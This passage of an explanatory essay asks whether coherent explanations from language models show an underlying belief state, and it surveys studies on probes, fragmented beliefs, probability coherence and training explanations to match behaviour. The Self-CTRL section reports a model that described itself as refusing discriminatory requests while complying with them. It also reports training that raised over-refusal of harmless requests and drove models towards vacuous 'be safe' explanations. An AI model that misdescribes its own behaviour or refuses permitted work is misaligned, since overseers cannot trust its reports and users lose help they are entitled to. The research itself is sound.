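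Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using classifiers that labeled claims true or false based on the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

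Their method of finding shared errors without knowing the right answers shows why contradictions are more useful than agreement. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error that anyone can spot without comparing the numbers. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and wrong. In the models' written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone revealed at least 11 percent. One claim in each pair is false by design, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary explanations, most of which are true.

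A checker trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, and nearly all its remaining errors will be ones that produce no contradiction. The same could happen if a lender trains its assistant to give explanations that fit together. The assistant's record would then probably be coherent whether or not it was true, so its coherence would be almost no evidence of its truth. Language models have some of this problem even before such training, because they learn from well-written text, in which false stories are as coherent as true ones. Contradictions would still be informative, because two contradictory explanations cannot both be true.

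An auditor who wants more confidence that Ana's contract is fixed-term therefore needs a source that doesn't share the assistant's errors. Fifty more runs leave the probability at 90 percent if the assistant always repeats its mistakes. But if her employer's records are right 98 percent of the time and the assistant hasn't seen them, one matching entry raises the probability to 99.8 percent.

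## Whether coherent explanations show an underlying belief state

The assistant's explanations come from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence about Ana's contract, though it may be better evidence about the assistant. One possible source is a belief state, a single lasting state that represents how things are and guides many different answers and actions.

Other things can be a shared origin too. Write $A$ for the agreement, $B$ for the hypothesis that a belief state produced it and $R$ for a rival hypothesis. Then

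$$\frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(R \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A \mid R)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(R)}.$$

If a belief state would produce matching explanations 95 percent of the time and the rival hypothesis would produce them only 19 percent of the time, agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the belief state by five. If the rival would also produce them 95 percent of the time, agreement does not change the odds.

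*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to factual knowledge. A model that correctly answers a question and several neighbouring questions is more likely to have a structured belief than to have only an isolated answer. The paper compares just these two possibilities, but an auditor of explanations has more to consider.

### Rival sources of agreement

At least four things besides a belief state could make the assistant's explanations agree. Each predicts something different in a suitable test.

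| Source of agreement | Test | If this source is responsible | If a belief state is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier answers | Change an earlier answer in the conversation to "permanent" and leave "fixed-term" in the file | Later explanations follow the changed answer | They follow the file or point out the mismatch |
| Consistent training text | Give the assistant unusual rules that favour fixed-term contracts | Explanations still treat the contract as a risk | They follow the rules |
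| An adopted persona | Replace the credit officer with a debt adviser | The facts about Ana change with the character | Only the tone and emphasis change |
| Training for agreement | Use kinds of cases and questions that the training left out | Agreement falls sharply | Agreement continues |

Copying is the easiest to rule out, because an auditor can ask each question in a new conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to forecast related events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95 percent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, both in separate conversations and within one. They then checked whether someone could bet against the models' probabilities and win whatever happened. Coherence within a single conversation is weaker evidence, since a model may only be fitting each new answer to the ones before it. *From Drift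 to Coherence* describes a process like this with multiple-choice questions, in which the models' probabilities drifted at first and then settled as the models took in more of their own output.

In a game of twenty questions, a player who has chosen no target can still answer consistently by making each new answer compatible with the earlier ones. A consistent transcript therefore proves little about whether the player had a target in mind. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose a secret target and answer "yes" or "no" to a user's guesses. The models struggled to keep to one target, and the target their answers implied shifted from turn to turn.

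Ana's file wasn't in the training text, so what the assistant says about the file can't have come from there. But the reason it gives could have, since plenty of people have written that fixed-term contracts are risky. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model trained on many authors has no fixed set of beliefs at the start of a text. It infers from the context what sort of author is writing, then predicts what else that author would believe. It can do this even for an author who thinks rutabagas are sentient. If individual authors are mostly coherent, the model's imitations of them will be coherent too.

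Pooling authors can also create contradictions that none of them made. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* traces inconsistent answers to this problem, which theorists of group decisions call a discursive dilemma. Suppose the training text has three authors:

| | Fixed-term workers have insecure incomes | Nobody with an insecure income should get a loan | Fixed-term workers should not get loans |
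|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | yes |
| Second author | yes | no | no |
| Third author | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every author is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects what follows from them.

Dragonevskiy shows that a perfect predictor of such text would change its answers with the style of the question. Suppose two authors are equally common, and one asserts a claim while the other denies it. Each writes in their own recognisable style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise in the other's. The best predictor then gives the claim a probability of $(1+\rho)/2$ in the first author's style and $(1-\rho)/2$ in the second's. If $\rho$ is 0.4, these are 70 and 30 percent. More data would not remove the gap, because style is evidence of who is writing in the training text. But Ana's choice of words is not evidence of how risky her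 contract is. An auditor can therefore ask the assistant the same question in the style of a bank manual and in that of a trade union leaflet. If the assistant's view of the risk changes with the style, it is probably imitating authors.

A persona is an unusual rival explanation because it could itself be what holds the belief. Philosophers have suggested that beliefs might belong to the model as a whole, to a single conversation, or to the model while it plays a certain character. If the credit officer and the debt adviser agree about what Ana's file contains and what led to the refusal, a state that doesn't depend on the character is the simpler explanation. If they disagree, each character might still have beliefs of its own, but those would be of little use to Ana because the lender can replace the character by changing one line of instructions.

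### What would count as a belief state

Whether the assistant passes these tests matters more on some accounts of belief than on others. Interpretationists look only at what a system does. In the version given by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Suppose we attribute to the assistant the belief that Ana's contract is fixed-term and the aim of following the lender's rules. If this lets us predict the refusal, the letter, the reply to a clerk and the advice about reapplying, then on this view the assistant has that belief, even if nobody has found it inside the model.

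Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want to look inside. A person who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows reveals which they think more likely, but a language model can't collect the dollar. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

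- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together across logically related sentences and survive rewording.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks when it produces its answers.

The first two standards are easy to meet by accident. Researchers usually look for signs of belief with a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity. One probe was over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not". It was apparently detecting something other than truth. Requiring coherence doesn't solve the problem, because "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check" can form patterns almost as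 coherent as "this is true".

Some evidence also points against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a language model could represent truth along different internal directions even for closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

The standard of use separates a belief from information that the model contains but doesn't use. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and the advice gets worse, the model was probably using that state. In Ana's case, researchers could find the state for "fixed-term", reverse it, and see whether the decision, the explanation and the advice about reapplying all changed. If only the explanation changed, the assistant would be using the state to write its letter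 but not to make the lending decision.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a program built to predict text can't have beliefs. They argue that it confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people keep track of truths because doing so helps them have descendants. Hofweber and colleagues are stricter, requiring that truth be part of what an internal state is for if it is to count as a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on causes, structure and function.

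None of these accounts treats coherent explanations as enough for belief. An interpretationist counts them as one kind of behaviour among many. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, and coherent explanations are indirect evidence about one of them, because that standard applies to what a probe finds rather than to what the model writes.

### Beliefs in fragments

Incoherent explanations don't rule out belief either. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these could be true, but not all three. Lewis explained in 1982 that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent, and that he acted on different fragments in different situations.

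Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea by asking what information a person can use for which task. Someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt" and still confirm at once that "dreamt" is one. If $K_t$ is what a system believes for the purposes of task $t$, fragmentation allows

$$\bot \notin Cn(K_t) \text{ for every } t, \quad \text{although} \quad \bot \in Cn\Big(\bigcup_t K_t\Big).$$

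The assistant could treat Ana's contract as fixed-term whenever it assesses risk and as permanent whenever it drafts a letter, and still have a belief about the contract within each kind of task.

Anyone can save the claim that a system has beliefs by adding a new fragment for every answer that doesn't fit, so a fair use of the idea has to predict where one fragment ends and the next begins. Suppose the auditor runs each task 50 times with varied wording. If the assistant treats the contract as fixed-term in 48 risk assessments and as permanent in 47 letters, two fragments explain the results well. If it says "fixed-term" in about half the runs of each task, it has no settled belief in either.

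Fragmentation also doesn't excuse the contradiction. When Lewis put his three beliefs together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest. In step 3, at least one of the assistant's statements about Ana's contract is false, however well each fits the task that produced it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a model that tracks truth piecemeal. They say it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them.

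### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea directly by asking whether a single number per case, representing how strongly a model believes something, could predict the model's answers to 16 different prompts about that case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

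| Domain | What the model reads | What it has to judge | A typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | What one player can see of a game | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Two versions of a survey experiment | Whether the average result is higher in the first | Which version to follow up |

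Three of the prompts ask for a judgment: a probability, a choice between five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these states no threshold. The remaining 12 present four decisions in three ways each. In the medical cases, the model should screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least some threshold, or if missing a case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, or it should accept a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. With a probability of $p$, the bet is worth taking when

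$$rp - (1-p) \geq 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \geq \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$ give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent. A model that estimates a patient's risk at 12 percent should therefore answer "yes" to the six prompts with thresholds of 5 or 10 percent and "no" to the other six.

Smolin and Wilder didn't assume that models follow these instructions exactly. They gave each case a hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and for each decision prompt $j$ they supposed that

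$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid z)}{P(\text{no} \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The two constants allow each prompt its own threshold and noise level. Once $z$ is fixed, the answers are independent, so $z$ alone has to account for any correlation between them. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three judgments to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the judgments.

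For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent) and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 percent of the predictive power, so asking for a probability was a good way to measure $z$.

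Smolin and Wilder then ran a harder test. They left out one domain, or one way of presenting the decisions, when estimating the constants, and then predicted the decisions in the omitted case. The predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation for the most capable models, but were considerably worse for the others. Consistent habits within one type of prompt would not be enough to produce the result for the most capable models.

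Weaker models also showed strong framing effects, answering equivalent questions differently. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was described differently. GPT-5.6 Terra largely avoided this. The weaker models' framing effects look more like one belief used in different ways than like separate fragments of belief, because one number still helped predict their answers across all three presentations.

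To compare a model with its individual conversations, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued each line of reasoning five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning came first. In a further experiment, answers from one line of reasoning usually helped to predict answers from another about the same case, but answers from the same line generally predicted better. So some of what looks like belief belongs to the model and some develops within a conversation. What develops within a conversation is hard to distinguish from copying, because all the answers that followed a line of reasoning were produced with the same text in view.

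*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar match between words and actions over a series of choices. Models had to find good settings for chemical experiments, and what they said about the settings fitted well with the ones they chose next.

How strongly this supports a belief state depends on what else could pass the test. A spreadsheet would pass perfectly if it calculated a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then compared the score with each threshold. An interpretationist may accept that the spreadsheet has a very simple belief, or say that it does too little for the word "belief" to be useful. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Because every prompt also repeats the whole case, the test shows that the model reliably reaches the same view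 of a patient, but not that it keeps that view between prompts.

The most important limit for explanations is that Smolin and Wilder tested judgments and decisions, not stated reasons. Their prompts asked the models to reason first, but they analyzed only the final answers. Two runs would count as perfectly coherent if both put Ana's risk of missing a payment at 30 percent, even if one said "because her contract is fixed-term" and the other "because her contract is permanent but her debts are high". A stated reason commits the system to several propositions and a connection between them, so one number can't represent it the way it can represent a view about one question.

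### Probabilities that don't fit together

Other work seems to point the opposite way. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a piece of text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, it was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of the model's first word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. With the first method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

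Both figures for Qwen come from the same weights and questions, so how incoherent the model appears depends heavily on the method used to get a probability from it. If Qwen has a degree of belief about a label, at least one of the methods measures it badly.

These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. All 16 of the kidney-disease prompts concern having the disease, and none asks for the probability of not having it, so a model that systematically gave too little probability to negative statements could still do well. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), on which Smolin and Wilder's method draws, distinguishes whether a system's stated beliefs fit its decisions from whether they obey the laws of probability, because neither guarantees the other. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* adds conditions under which the probabilities a model reports could not be the real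 beliefs of a rational agent.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied how models change their probabilities when evidence arrives. They measured the "information processing gap", the distance between a model's actual change and the change that Bayes' rule requires. With some methods of taking in evidence, the models' changes were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often led to better task results than exact calculation.

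An example shows how that can happen. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50 percent probability that Ana's contract is permanent. It estimates that 90 percent of applicants with a permanent contract could produce a letter like hers, and 10 percent of those without one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the assistant answers 75 percent, it contradicts its own estimates. But that answer is correct if forgeries are common and the second figure should have been 30 percent. The final answer would then be more accurate than the estimates meant to support it. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places.

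This is evidence against the idea that a single belief state supplies every probability a model reports. It also suggests that some information influences a model's conclusions without being reflected in the estimates it gives when asked. That should worry anyone who relies on stated reasons, because an assistant could have a stable and sensible view of Ana's application and still explain poorly what that view is based on. Overall, the evidence is much more consistent with capable models having a rough degree of belief that guides their judgments and decisions than with their having a precise set of probabilities.

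### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed this out in 1942, and the usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. If the assistant wrote "Ana's contract is fixed-term, but I don't believe that it is", Ana would be confused by the letter. So if a model avoids such sentences, one might take that as a sign that it connects what it asserts with what it believes.

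Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked 12 models whether sentences of this kind, based on 200 statements and spoken by an imaginary person called Robin, made sense. Overall, the models accepted the sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences never made the models accept them more often. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence far more often, by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning and 40 without. For ordinary sentences, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

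These answers suggest a good understanding of assertion, but they did not always match the models' answers to two more questions from Zheng and colleagues. One asked what Robin would say in various situations, and the other asked which situations could lead her to say a given sentence. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that a gate is closed, but she believes it is open. When asked what she would say, the models answered that she would assert only that the gate is not closed. But when given the sentence "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they included this situation among those that could lead her to say it. Longer reasoning made such mismatches more common. The reasoning often relied on recalled knowledge about the paradox, and models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning.

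The models therefore seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Training text clearly produced the right answers without the understanding those answers would normally suggest. This doesn't show that models lack beliefs, since the questions were about Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. A person can misjudge Moore's paradox and still believe that it is raining. But an assistant that never writes "I don't believe that" after a stated reason may only have learned that people don't write such things.

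### Training explanations and behaviour to match

Training for agreement is the hardest rival explanation to separate from an underlying belief state, because the training might work by creating such a state. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model whose behavior does not match its own description. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B answered that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination or stereotypes. But it complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

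One method has the model describe its behaviour in one context and act in another where it can't see the description. It then rewards the model when the description predicts the action. Training can change the descriptions to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the descriptions, or both.

The clearest experiment uses 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. A model learned to write out realistic sequences of flips for them. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the bias. For 40 others, it had to work out from its own flips what to state. If a sequence of $n$ flips contains $h$ heads, a stated bias of $b$ earns the score

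$$h \log b + (n-h)\log(1-b).$$

If 70 of a model's 100 coin flips are heads, stating a bias of 0.7 scores −61.1 and stating 0.5 scores −69.3, so the model scores highest by describing its own flips correctly.

Before this training, the model's stated biases for the 40 coins matched its own flips worse than guessing the average for every coin would have, with an $R^2$ of −0.23. Afterwards, $R^2$ was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model had also learned to flip the remaining ten coins but had never been trained to describe them. For these, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had directly learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

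The second experiment concerns rules for handling sensitive requests. The model itself scored how well its responses followed the rules it stated, judging in several roles with different ethical outlooks.

- **Training the explanations:** another model used the stated rules to write requests that the trained model ought to refuse. It actually refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent afterwards. Where the rules implied that it would help, it did so 99 percent of the time. The explanations' value for prediction, measured as a share of the room for improvement as in the work of Mayne and colleagues, rose from −0.09 to 0.81.
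- **Training the behaviour:** the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard safety test fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. But the explanations' predictive value was −0.29, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent.
- **Training both:** 3.5 percent of the harmful requests succeeded, and the predictive value was 0.66.

Agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour seems to be weak evidence of an underlying belief state when developers have trained for that agreement. If training rewards a match, one will appear whether a single state guides both or the model has learned two separate habits that fit each other, so $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(A \mid R)$ in the formula for the odds are almost equal. The match may also be uninformative. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards explaining everything with the principle "be safe", which is hard to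 contradict and useless for prediction. They had to add further rewards and more structured questions to prevent this.

Training for coherent probabilities can fail in the same way. Half of Dragonevskiy's first training runs settled on uninformative answers. For instance, a model that assigns 50 percent to every statement and its negation is perfectly coherent but gives no useful information. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this in the smaller model, but a larger one became almost completely confident about most questions, which also makes probabilities look coherent.

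On the other side, how an ability came about doesn't determine what it is. A thermometer calibrated against a reference at two temperatures still gives an informative reading at a third. Parents and teachers also train children to make their words match their deeds, yet few people conclude that consistent adults have no beliefs. The results for the ten coins support this reply. The model wasn't trained to describe those coins, so memorised descriptions can't explain the improvement. The most natural explanation is that it had learned to report something that already guided its flips.

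DebateLab@KIT describes a different kind of training with a similar result. Models wrote down their own judgments and what followed from them, then trained on that text. This substantially reduced their inconsistencies. It also let a newly learned belief spread sensibly to related ones, which didn't happen without the self-training. If training had only made two habits match on old questions, we wouldn't expect them to change together when the model learned something new.

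The second side seems stronger, but only for agreement beyond the training. Matching explanations are very weak evidence on the kinds of cases that were rewarded in training. They are stronger evidence on new kinds of cases, especially where the model has just learned something that should change several answers at once. Pres and colleagues found that agreement also improved on requests from categories and principles they had left out of the training. They did not test requests designed to expose a mismatch, and they expect the method may miss rare behaviour.

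The direction of the training also matters. If a lender trains the assistant's explanations to fit its decisions, a good match on new applications suggests that the explanations describe something already present in the assistant. If the lender trains the decisions to fit the explanations, "because her contract is fixed-term" is more like a rule the assistant has learned to follow. Ana could rely on either kind of explanation when deciding whether to wait for a permanent contract. But in the second case, she can learn little from it about why the assistant declined her before the training, because the training changed how the assistant decides.
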